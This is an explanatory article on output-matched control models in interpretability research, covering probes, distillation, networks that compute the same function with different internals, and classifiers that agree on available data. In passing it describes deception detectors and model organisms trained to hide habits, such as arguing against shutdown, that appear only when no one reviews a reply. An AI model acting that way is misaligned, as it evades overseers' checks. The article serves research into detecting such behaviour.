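# Output-matched control models: separating what a network knows from what it says

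## What an output-matched control is and what it is meant to show

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One aim is to help developers detect when a model has information that its answers do not reveal, for example when it deliberately underperforms in a safety test. Researchers have built several tools meant to detect this from the inside, and an output-matched control is a way to check those tools. The control is a second model that gives the same outputs as the first but lacks the hidden knowledge, so a tool that detects knowledge should distinguish the two.

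The check matters because the usual comparison is confounded. Suppose researchers train a model to keep a secret, and a detector distinguishes it from an ordinary model 95 times in 100. The two models also differ in what they say. The secretive one dodges questions, changes the subject and perhaps writes shorter replies, so the detector may be picking up the evasion rather than the secret.

Detectors do make this kind of mistake. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two deception detectors that an earlier team had trained on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used replies that contained falsehoods but no deceit: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", and an actor rehearsing a line. The detectors raised false alarms on 87 to 100 percent of these replies. The actor's lines were lies from one of the original datasets, repeated word for word but without the deceit. When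 the model paraphrased or translated such lines, the false-alarm rate stayed below 36 percent. Gupta and colleagues tested only two detectors on one model and do not claim that every detector fails this way.

### The basic terms

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. The model's weights are fixed after training, but its activations depend on the input, so the last word of "The capital of France is" has different activations from the last word of "The capital of Peru is".

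A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a coefficient, add the results and compare the sum with a threshold. To build a truth probe, a researcher might record the activations at the last word of 500 true and 500 false statements, fit the coefficients, and test the probe on new statements.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative cases above positive ones.

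Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand conversations in which the assistant refuses to name a codeword. A model organism is a model that researchers have fine-tuned to have a known behaviour or secret, so that they can test detection methods on it. For example, in *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to bring up submarines whenever a conversation touched on military matters.

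In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities, such as 70 percent for "Paris" and 20 percent for "Lyon", or it can learn from text that the teacher wrote. Distillation is therefore an obvious way to make an output-matched control.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For distributions P and Q over possible outputs y,

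KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

and the unit is the nat. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If model A answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, while model B gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence from A to B is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 nats.

### The design

Call the informed model A and the control B, and let S be the matching set, the inputs on which researchers have made or shown the two models' outputs to agree. The design has two conditions:

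- A(x) = B(x) for every input x in S.
- A has the knowledge in question and B does not.

If a model picks its words at random, A(x) stands for the whole distribution of possible replies.

Therefore, no test based on outputs alone can separate the models on S. Such a test scores an input and a reply, and since both models give the same replies, they get the same scores and the test's AUROC is 0.5. This is true even if the test is a panel of human readers or a language model acting as judge. It is also true of a long series of follow-up questions, provided that the whole conversation belongs to S. So if a probe on the activations does separate A from B on these inputs, it has detected a difference that is not in the outputs.

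*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that when two hypotheses about a model predict identical behaviour on every input an evaluator tries, only another kind of evidence can decide between them, possibly the model's internal states. Internal states can help only if they differ under the two hypotheses, and the paper does not claim that current tools are good enough to find the difference. The same problem arises in a simpler setting when classifiers follow different rules but agree on all the available data.

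None of this carries over to inputs outside the set S. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes five pairs of models built from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each pair had a model organism with one bad habit, such as leaving out an obvious danger or arguing against its own shutdown, and a control without it. The organism showed the habit only when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) indicated that nobody would review the reply. The researchers tried ten techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour, with 100 replies per technique from each model. A judge model found the habit at indistinguishable rates in organism and control, so an auditor who didn't think of the no-review prompt would have judged the two models in each pair identical.

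Further training did separate the models. Kane and colleagues briefly trained both models in each pair on blatant examples of the habit, updating only 5 percent of the weights, and in all five pairs the organism came to show the habit more strongly than its control. This does not contradict the argument about output tests, because the training changed the models, and their agreement on S held only before that change.

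*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives another reason to distrust agreement on a convenient set of inputs. Those inputs may be easy, and unusual ones tend to bring out differences. The survey also notes an asymmetry that output-matched controls rely on. Networks with different outputs must have different internal representations at some layer, unless the final classification step explains the whole difference, but networks with the same outputs may or may not differ inside.

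### How close the match is

"The same outputs" can mean at least three things, and published comparisons differ a good deal in which one they achieve.

The loosest kind of match is in overall score. Two models that each answer 80 percent of questions correctly may still disagree on as many as 40 percent of them, if they never get the same question wrong. A test that compares their answers question by question could then easily tell them apart. Szablewski and colleagues matched their models at this level, adjusting the learning rate and the amount of training data until nearly all versions showed the planted behaviour at a rate within six percentage points of a reference version. This removes the worry that one version is easier to detect because it misbehaves more often, but two versions may still misbehave on different prompts.

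A match by answer is stricter because it requires the two models' most probable answers to agree on every input. The probabilities behind those answers can still differ widely. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen model whether conclusions followed from premises, and the model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, half of them wrongly. A program that always prints YES would match every one of those answers. But the gap between the model's scores for YES and NO was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887), so anyone who could see those scores could tell the model from the program.

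The strictest match is in the full output probabilities, and KL divergence is the common measure of how close two models come to it. The yes/no models in the example above match by answer, since "yes" is the more likely answer for both, but over 100 sampled replies A would output "yes" about 90 times and B about 60. If the divergence is D nats, then for any test that uses a single reply to distinguish the models, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate cannot exceed √(D/2). For A and B, D = 0.23, which gives a bound of 0.34, and the best possible test achieves 0.30. Divergence adds up over independent replies, so a test may be able to distinguish imperfectly matched models using fifty replies even if it cannot do so using one.

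A low average divergence can also hide disagreements on particular answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed a small set of internal features from Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and found a mean divergence of 0.11 nats between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Removing sets of this kind still flipped between 13 and 27 percent of its True/False answers. Readers of an output-matched study therefore need to know the share of answers on which its two models differ, as well as the average divergence.

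### What else differs between the two models

In some output-matched pairs, one model has the knowledge and the other lacks it. In others, both models have the same planted behaviour and differ only in training history (the starting weights, the data and its order, and the training objective). One model might have learned a fondness for submarines from example conversations and the other from invented news articles. If a detector succeeds on the first model and fails on the second, the behaviour can't explain the difference, so the detector depends on training history.

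The two kinds of pairs overlap. A difference in knowledge always comes with a difference in training history, because something in training put the knowledge into A and not into B. A researcher can at most keep the rest of the history alike, using the same starting weights, number of training steps and kind of text, and change only the secret. Research on unlearning, which tries to make models forget, has a similar control in the never-exposed model, which is trained without the data in question.

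These aims conflict in distillation. Starting the student from the teacher's own base model keeps their histories close, but the student can then pick up the teacher's traits from data that never mention them, an effect known as subliminal learning. A student that has learned the secret this way can't serve as a control. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this by giving students a different base model from their teachers. This is a drawback for a knowledge comparison, because the two models then differ in everything that went into their original training.

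### An invented example

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers create an informed model by fine-tuning a base model on documents that contain a codeword and on conversations in which the assistant declines to discuss codewords. The control model is fine-tuned only on the conversations, and its replies match the informed model's on the test prompts. The researchers then apply a probe for concealment to replies from both models and from the original base model.

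| Model | Has the codeword | Declines to discuss it | Replies the probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed model | yes | yes | 90% |
| Output-matched control | no | yes | 70% |
| Untouched base model | no | no | 5% |

The probe shows a gap of 85 points against the base model, with an AUROC of 0.925 when treated as a yes-or-no detector. Against the control, the gap is 20 points and the AUROC is 0.60. The control therefore scores 65 points above the base model, even though it has no codeword to conceal. Those 65 points may come from the evasive replies or from some mark that fine-tuning on the conversations left in both fine-tuned models, and this comparison cannot distinguish the two.

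The remaining 20 points don't measure knowledge either, because the informed model also read documents that the control never saw and went through more training. Suppose the researchers add a fourth model, trained on the same documents with the codeword cut out, and the probe flags 87 percent of its replies. Then 17 of the 20 points come from training on the documents, and at most 3 come from the codeword. The subtraction is also limited because flag rates can't exceed 100 percent. With the control at 70 percent, the gap can be at most 30 points, so if a probe responds strongly to both evasiveness and knowledge, the gap would understate its response to knowledge.

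The gap of 20 points also comes from a single pair of models. With 10,000 replies from each, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be about one point either way, but that margin covers only the variation from drawing new prompts for the same two models, not the variation from training them again. Treating it as if it covered both is an error that Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls pseudoreplication, describing one case as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". For a claim about a kind of training or a kind of secret, the experimental unit is the trained pair, and here there is only one.

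Retraining a model with the same recipe can change its benchmark score by several points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project to make models reason in Greek, three runs of one fine-tuning recipe differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 6.3 points between two recipes would take about 11 runs of each. A probe's flag rate might vary less than accuracy. The share of the reasoning written in Greek, for example, was the same in all three runs. But checking whether a given probe's flag rate is stable requires repeating the training.

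Testing several controls against one informed model does not fully solve the problem, because every comparison shares that model's peculiarities. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), which compares many models in pairs, found uncertainty intervals two to three times wider when it resampled whole models than when it resampled pairs. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) saw an apparent difference between models rewarded for deceiving and models merely told to deceive, but it did not reappear in behaviourally matched pairs from other model families. When a pair was made by fine-tuning, researchers can often address this problem by retraining both models with new seeds. They usually can't do this for differences that arise in a model's original training because, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges, most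 models are not available in versions trained from different seeds.

### What counts as knowledge

Knowledge here means information that affects what a model does under at least some prompts. Decodable information is whatever a probe can recover from the activations, which may include a lot that the model never uses. In Jayabahu's experiments, for example, the prompt states a secret bit outright and a probe recovers it, but Jayabahu warns that the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that a probe may rely on a feature that merely accompanies the property of interest, as word frequency accompanies part of speech, and that later layers may ignore the property.

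*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a clear case of information that is present in a model but not used in its answer. On trials where a model had just answered incorrectly, a probe on its last layer recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the chance rate.

To show that a model uses information in its activations, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. Tiwari and colleagues tested a truth probe this way. They broke the activations down into thousands of separate features, then ranked the features by how much weight the probe gave them and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. About 12 percent of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for the same number of features that ranked high only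 for the probe and 1 percent for random features. Most of the features this probe weighted heavily therefore carried decodable information but had little effect on the answer.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, took the opposite approach and added a signal. The study found a direction in the activations that marks which of several options a model recognises as correct. Adding that direction to a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose it 18.9 percent of the time, against 0.5 percent for random directions. This is evidence that the model uses the information, though the intervention failed about four times in five. The study also found that a probe that appeared to detect beliefs scored 0.985 by tracking the model's output, and fell to chance in a test where belief and output conflicted.

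Villuri and colleagues use "know" differently. They say that a model knows something to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from the internal state, and expresses it to the degree that the answer reveals it. Their definition is easier to measure, but it counts any successful probe as having found knowledge, which is the inference an output-matched control is meant to test.

Controls for probes existed before this design and mostly tested the probe itself. Researchers gave the probe randomly assigned labels to see how much it could memorise, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts. They also tried probes on networks with random, untrained weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that probes which recover the board position from a network trained on the game Othello fail on an untrained network.

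Using a pair of models also requires showing that the informed model is informed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The model is probably giving a trained response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises the same doubt about model organisms in general, because it is hard to rule out that they learned only a pattern of inputs and outputs, with no secret behind it. If model A learned only such a pattern, it has no secret to detect, so failing to separate A from B does not count against a detector.

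The natural way to show that A is informed is to find a prompt that makes it output the knowledge. Dingeto, for example, counts an ability as concealed when a prompt, a password or a trigger brings it back without any change to the weights. Such a prompt must lie outside the matching set, because A and B give different outputs on it. So if knowledge means usable information, a pair that differs in knowledge cannot match on every possible input. Two networks that did match on every input could still compute their outputs differently.

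## Networks that compute the same function with different internals

Two networks can give the same output on every input and still have different activations, even when neither has any knowledge that the other lacks. This is easiest to prove for a network with two layers and no nonlinear step between them.

### A two-layer linear network

Such a network multiplies its input x by a table of weights (a matrix) W₁ to get the hidden activity h, then multiplies h by a second matrix W₂ to get the output y:

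h = W₁x, y = W₂h = W₂W₁x.

An invertible matrix Q is one whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, undoes. For any such Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity from h to Qh. The output stays the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel in W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, leaving W₂W₁x. There are infinitely many choices of Q, so infinitely many networks compute this function.

Here is an example with Q = [2 1; 1 1], where the semicolon separates the rows.

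| | Original network | Transformed network |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | [1 0; 0 1] | [2 1; 1 1] |
| W₂ | [1 1; 1 −1] | [0 1; 2 −3] |
| Hidden activity for input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Hidden activity for input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output for input (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output for input (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

In the original network, the two inputs produce perpendicular hidden activity (cosine 0). In the transformed network, they produce nearly parallel activity (cosine 0.95). A researcher looking only at the activations might conclude that the transformed network treats the two inputs as almost the same, but its outputs show that it does not.

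Suppose a probe outputs "input (1, 0)" whenever the first hidden unit is above 0.5. It is right for both inputs on the original network, but it outputs (1, 0) for both on the transformed network. Retraining the probe solves this. If a linear probe with coefficients p works on h, a probe with coefficients pQ⁻¹ gives the same scores on Qh. So when a probe fails to transfer from one model to another, the second model may still have the information in a different arrangement.

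Retraining doesn't remove every difference, because a network can carry information that its output never uses. For example, both networks could receive a third input that is unrelated to the first two and has no effect on the output. One network could then be given an extra hidden unit that copies the third input and has outgoing weights of zero. The outputs would still agree everywhere and the extra unit would add no knowledge, but a probe for the third input could reach an AUROC of 1 on that network and only 0.5 on the other.

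### When the function does fix the representation

Some training procedures narrow the choice of Q. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) proves that if two linear networks solve the same task with the smallest possible weights (the smallest sum of squares), their similarity matrices must be identical. A similarity matrix lists, for every pair of inputs, the dot product of the hidden activity they produce. Because these dot products match, the two networks' hidden activity can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which changes what individual neurons do but preserves all lengths and angles.

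In the example above, the squared weights add up to 6 in the original network and 21 in the transformed one. The smallest possible total is about 5.66, and in every network with that total, the two inputs produce perpendicular activity vectors of equal length.

Training doesn't always reach the minimum. When Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from small random weights, the individual neurons differed but the similarity matrices were nearly identical. Two networks trained from large random weights also learned the same function as each other, but their similarity matrices differed.

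*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes the full set of solutions for two-layer linear networks. Without a constraint on the size of the weights or hidden activity, almost any hidden activity is possible. For example, the researchers chose weights that solved a task about a hierarchy of items and made the plotted hidden activity form the shape of an elephant. Minimising the weights fixes the similarity matrix, and so does minimising the hidden activity together with the output weights. These two rules generally give different matrices, so two networks can both be minimal in a reasonable sense and still differ internally.

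They also let networks drift at random among weights that solve the task and tried some common tools for comparing representations along the way:

- A linear decoder trained on the starting activity quickly became inaccurate, although the function had not changed.
- Correlations between similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably unless both networks were of a minimal type.
- How well one network's activity predicted another's by linear regression depended mainly on the types of solution, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

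Adding noise to the inputs causes the same expected error in every network with the same overall function, because the error depends only on the product W₂W₁. But the error from adding noise to the weights depends on how large the weights and the hidden activity are. In the example, a small amount of equal noise in every weight would cause about 3.5 times as much squared error in the transformed network as in the original (21 divided by 6). A test that perturbs the weights can therefore distinguish two models that give the same output for every input and differ only in how they split the computation between layers.

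Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different internals. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its activity on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied changes that preserve the function exactly. They showed that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of these changes consists of adding, duplicating and rescaling hidden features. With enough spare neurons, such changes can make the similarity matrices of two networks that compute the same function nearly uncorrelated. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights makes the matrix unique, as in the linear case.

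Which solution a network learns depends on details of training that have little to do with the task. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer linear networks to reproduce their input from noisy examples. The networks had residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so setting all weights to zero would have solved the task. Instead, when the noise was equal in all directions, the networks learned two layers that were close to rotations and cancelled each other out. Unequal noise stretched some directions more than others, in a pattern that recurred across runs. Writing each weight matrix as a product of two matrices does not change which functions the network can compute, but with this change, training drove the weights to zero.

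These are toy models, and the theory covers only the linear ones. They still raise a problem for controls, because an incidental difference between two training recipes can change the network's internals in the same way in every run, and averaging over seeds will not remove that effect.

### Exact and approximate matches in language models

A language model's outputs constrain its last layer quite tightly, according to a theorem that Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) discuss in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* The theorem covers models that turn a final list of activations into probabilities over a fixed set of outputs, as most language models do with tokens. If two such models have final lists of the same length and assign exactly the same probabilities, one model's final activations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, provided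 the activations and output weights vary in enough directions.

This is the same freedom in Q, and it affects linear probing. If an informed model and its control had exactly the same full output probabilities, and the matching set were varied enough, a linear probe retrained on each model's final activations would do equally well on both. Any difference in what linear probes can decode would have to come from earlier layers, which the theorem does not constrain.

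The guarantee fails when outputs match only approximately, as they do in real pairs of models. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs whose KL divergence shrinks towards zero while their final activations stay far from any linear relation. They did this by making both models more and more confident. Once nearly all the probability is on the top answer, the small probabilities of the other answers contribute little to the divergence, even though they carry the information about how the activations are arranged. Some classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, also had quite dissimilar representations despite performing about equally well. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, so large models may vary less than small ones.

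### The skull, the butterfly and the apple

The examples so far are either constructed or very simple. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that had arrived at the same function in different ways. Each network draws a single image, one pixel at a time. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputs a colour. The complete image therefore shows the network's output over its whole range of inputs. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can draw it as an image too.

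The first network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated the networks that generated them, sometimes adding neurons or connections, to make the next 15. Users could publish an image for others to continue from, and they didn't have to aim for a particular picture. In the ancestry of the skull image, left-right symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull.

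The second network was a copy made by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce an error. Kumar and colleagues first rebuilt each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then gave this architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the evolved network's image at 256 by 256 pixels. (Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the skull's original, sparser wiring.) The resulting skull, butterfly and apple look the same as the originals, though the output values match closely rather than exactly.

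In pictures of the evolved skull network's hidden neurons, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The copy's hidden layers contain irregular patchworks, and the two sides become symmetric only at the output. The butterfly copy encodes the left and right wings separately, and the apple copy mixes the stem with the body, while the evolved apple network keeps them apart. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved networks' organization a unified factored representation and the copies' organization a fractured entangled representation.

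They also ran weight sweeps, gradually changing one weight and watching how the image changed. Some sweeps of the evolved skull network opened the skull's mouth or closed one eye, and changing one weight in the apple network swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the copies mostly distorted the image, often breaking its symmetry.

Given the linear derivation, the copies might be just as orderly as the evolved networks and only appear disordered because of an unlucky Q. Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. They redrew the skull copy's layers along the directions in which its activity varied most, which made them look only slightly more organised. They also swept groups of weights in random directions, and the evolved network still changed coherently while the copy did not. These checks address rotations, but not every possible transformation. Copies built from a more conventional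 type of neuron were also disordered.

The cause of the difference is harder to identify. The evolved networks grew gradually from small ones, selected by people who liked images that varied in interesting ways, and the copies had none of this history. Each image also has only one evolved network, and nobody can rerun its evolution. The evidence in this first paper is largely visual, and although Kumar and colleagues published every sweep, they chose which ones to display.

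Two later papers quantify the comparison. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the original paper, trained the networks further on only part of an image. For the skull, they trained the region around the mouth towards an open mouth and back for 30 cycles, and measured the damage to the rest of the face. The evolved network kept the face largely intact, while the gradient-descent network's image steadily degraded, even with the best settings from a search over network sizes, optimisers and neuron types.

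The new mouth images came from sweeping a weight in the evolved network, which could have favoured that network. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to produce two other targets, a different open mouth and a smaller nose. Over 20 seeds the evolved network again forgot less, though they report that not every target they tried worked equally well. The advantage also depended on the type of change, as both kinds of network degraded badly when an arbitrary X was painted on one side of the skull.

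This matters for any test that trains two matched models further and compares the results. Kane and colleagues, for example, used brief extra training to separate each of their model organisms from its control. The skull networks also diverge under extra training, though neither has a hidden habit, so a gap in one pair is weak evidence of one. All five of Kane's pairs moved in the same direction, which is stronger evidence.

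Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), an independent group, questioned how general the disorder is. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, they found that gradient descent can produce partly orderly networks for the same three images. Keeping the evolved wiring and retraining the other weights gave some symmetric intermediate features. So did repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others, which in one case cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343. To score a network, they changed each weight slightly and counted how often an image-reading model still recognised the object. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three images. The group's own method scored above zero on each, and did best at a particular depth for each image. None of the optimisers they tried recovered the evolved solution.

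On this evidence, wiring, depth and the choice of optimiser all affect how orderly a network becomes, so the original contrast isn't simply between evolution and gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues had allowed for this, citing earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when aimed at a fixed target image.

### How far this applies to language models

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may be fractured in the same way. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that the model had separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 got such sums right, which they acknowledge could mean either that it unified the procedures or that it only learned to cover more cases.

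But that example doesn't involve a matched pair, and no one has an "evolved" language model to compare with an ordinary one. The image networks learned a single picture, with training data at every point of a small grid. Language models learn from varied text, use a different architecture and face far more inputs than anyone could check. Do and colleagues left out transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because it is unclear what an orderly solution would look like in one.

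The skull shows that networks with the same behaviour can have very different internals, but it doesn't show how common this is in language models. The differences are probably smaller in most output-matched pairs, because researchers usually fine-tune both models from the same base weights. But a secret might also change the internals only slightly, and a detector could easily mistake ordinary variation for a secret.

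### Measuring the difference when nothing of interest differs

A control experiment therefore needs a baseline for how much matched models differ when they have the same knowledge. One way to get it is to train several informed models and several controls with different seeds, then measure the internal difference between every pair of models. With five of each kind, 25 pairs contain an informed model and a control, and 20 contain two models of the same kind. If the knowledge affects the internals, the average difference should be larger for the mixed pairs than for the same-kind pairs.

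The number of models limits how convincing this can be. Ten models can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. If the knowledge made no difference, each split would be equally likely to show the largest gap, so the true grouping would do so by chance about once in 126 experiments. With three models of each kind there are only 10 splits, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten. With four of each kind there are 35 splits, so four is the smallest equal group size that can meet the usual 5 percent standard.

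The measure of difference between two models should suit the claim being tested. To show that one model contains information that the other lacks, researchers should retrain the probe on each model, since a transferred probe may fail only because the second model represents the same information differently. To show that a finished detector works on new models, they should test it unchanged on pairs that were not used to build it.

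Training with new seeds also does not remove any differences between the two recipes, as the experiments by Arditi and colleagues illustrate. The recipes should therefore share even incidental settings, such as the optimiser and the weight penalties. Differences between whole training methods, such as learning from documents or from conversations, need a separate comparison.

A detector's score should also be compared with its score on two controls that differ only in their training seed. If a detector separates an informed model's replies from a control's with an AUROC of 0.85, but separates the two controls' replies with an AUROC of 0.80, then the 0.85 is poor evidence that it has detected the informed model's knowledge.

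## Classifiers that agree on the available data but follow different rules

Networks that compute the same function agree on every input, but in practice agreement usually covers only the data researchers have. Two classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories, such as true and false statements) can agree on all of that data while following different rules, and then disagree on unusual inputs.

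In 2024 the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks posed a problem he called "discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers". A task has a full range of inputs, D, and a smaller ambiguous set, Dₐ, which is matched by answer because classifiers C₁ and C₂ always give the same answer on it. One classifier does so for the intended reason and the other does not. A researcher who can inspect both classifiers' activations on Dₐ has to work out which one will be more accurate on all of D.

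In the hard version of the problem, the researcher has no task inputs from outside Dₐ. In the relaxed version, the researcher also has inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but not the correct answers. Both versions allow the use of general text, such as the underlying language model's training data, but not correctly labelled examples of disagreement, because these would immediately show which classifier is right.

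Marks worries that people often train AI systems on human approval, which a system can earn by doing the right thing or by doing what looks right. For example, one classifier might mark statements as true when they are true, and another when intelligent people would believe them. The two would agree on every statement that people can judge reliably. Similarly, one classifier might detect whether the contents of a vault are safe, and another whether the security cameras show them to be safe. These would give the same answers until somebody tampered with the cameras. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a benchmark for the second kind of problem. It fits the relaxed version because it includes trustworthy examples along with unlabelled ones that may involve tampering.

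### The gender-and-profession experiment

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied a simple case of this problem using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Their ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every biography correctly using either profession or gender. They kept a balanced set for the final test, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

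The classifier is a linear model fitted to activations from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. The activations came from one layer and were averaged over all the tokens of each biography in the ambiguous set. On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time and their profession 61.9 percent of the time.

Those two figures are enough to work out how the classifier behaved, because gender and profession point to the same answer in half of the balanced biographies and to opposite answers in the other half. The classifier must have been right on about 99 percent of the first half and followed gender on about three quarters of the second.

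The researchers next had to find out, from the ambiguous set alone, what information the classifier relied on. Single neurons are a poor place to look because most of them respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features:

x = Σ fᵢ(x) · vᵢ + b + ε(x).

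Here x is the list of activations, each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i (zero or more), b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of x the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises the squared length of ε plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token, and in practice the rest often correspond to something a person can recognise. For each part of Pythia-70M, the researchers trained an autoencoder on about 2 billion tokens of general text, with 64 features for every number in the activations. The error ε, which nobody can interpret, contained between 1 and 17 percent of the variation.

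The features come without names. To interpret one, a researcher reads the passages in which it is most active, looks at which words it makes the model more likely to output, and guesses what it represents. The method then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's error on the ambiguous set. This produced 67 influential features.
2. Inspect each one by hand. The researchers judged that 55 of the 67 had nothing to do with profession, and nearly all of these concerned gender. One was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Among the 12 they kept was a feature for words such as "nurse" and "RN".
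3. Set the 55 features to zero whenever the model reads a biography.
4. Fit the linear classifier again on the same ambiguous set, with those features still switched off.

The table shows percent accuracy on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. The last column gives results for the same experiment on Google's larger Gemma-2-2B, where the researchers removed 43 of 46 influential features.

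| Classifier | Profession (Pythia) | Gender (Pythia) | Worst group (Pythia) | Profession (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 |
| Same number of random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Removed, then refitted | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 |
| Trained on labelled balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 |

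After refitting, the classifiers were as accurate as ones trained on the balanced labels, although nobody had used a labelled male nurse or female professor to correct them. Removing random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features mattered. The researchers also removed the 55 features that most affected the classifier's accuracy for gender on the balanced set, which requires data that the hard version forbids. This also gave 88.5 percent on Pythia, no better than choosing features by hand. The Gemma result is slightly weaker evidence than the Pythia one, because Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to pick the layer at which the original classifier was most biased.

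### Objections to the experiment

The problem as posed has two classifiers to diagnose, but the experiment had only the biased one. Marks expects that this made the task harder, since there was no sound classifier to compare it with.

The classifier trained on balanced data, the obvious partner for the biased one, wouldn't have matched it very well. Judging by its accuracies, it was right on about 92 percent of male professors and female nurses, against 99 percent for the biased classifier, so the two would have disagreed on at least 7 percent of the biographies where they were supposed to agree. If both had used the same layer of Pythia-70M, they would also have had the same activations, because only the final linear step differs. A probe for gender would then have scored the same on both. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to measure how much each classifier's answer depends on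 gender, as the first step of the method does.

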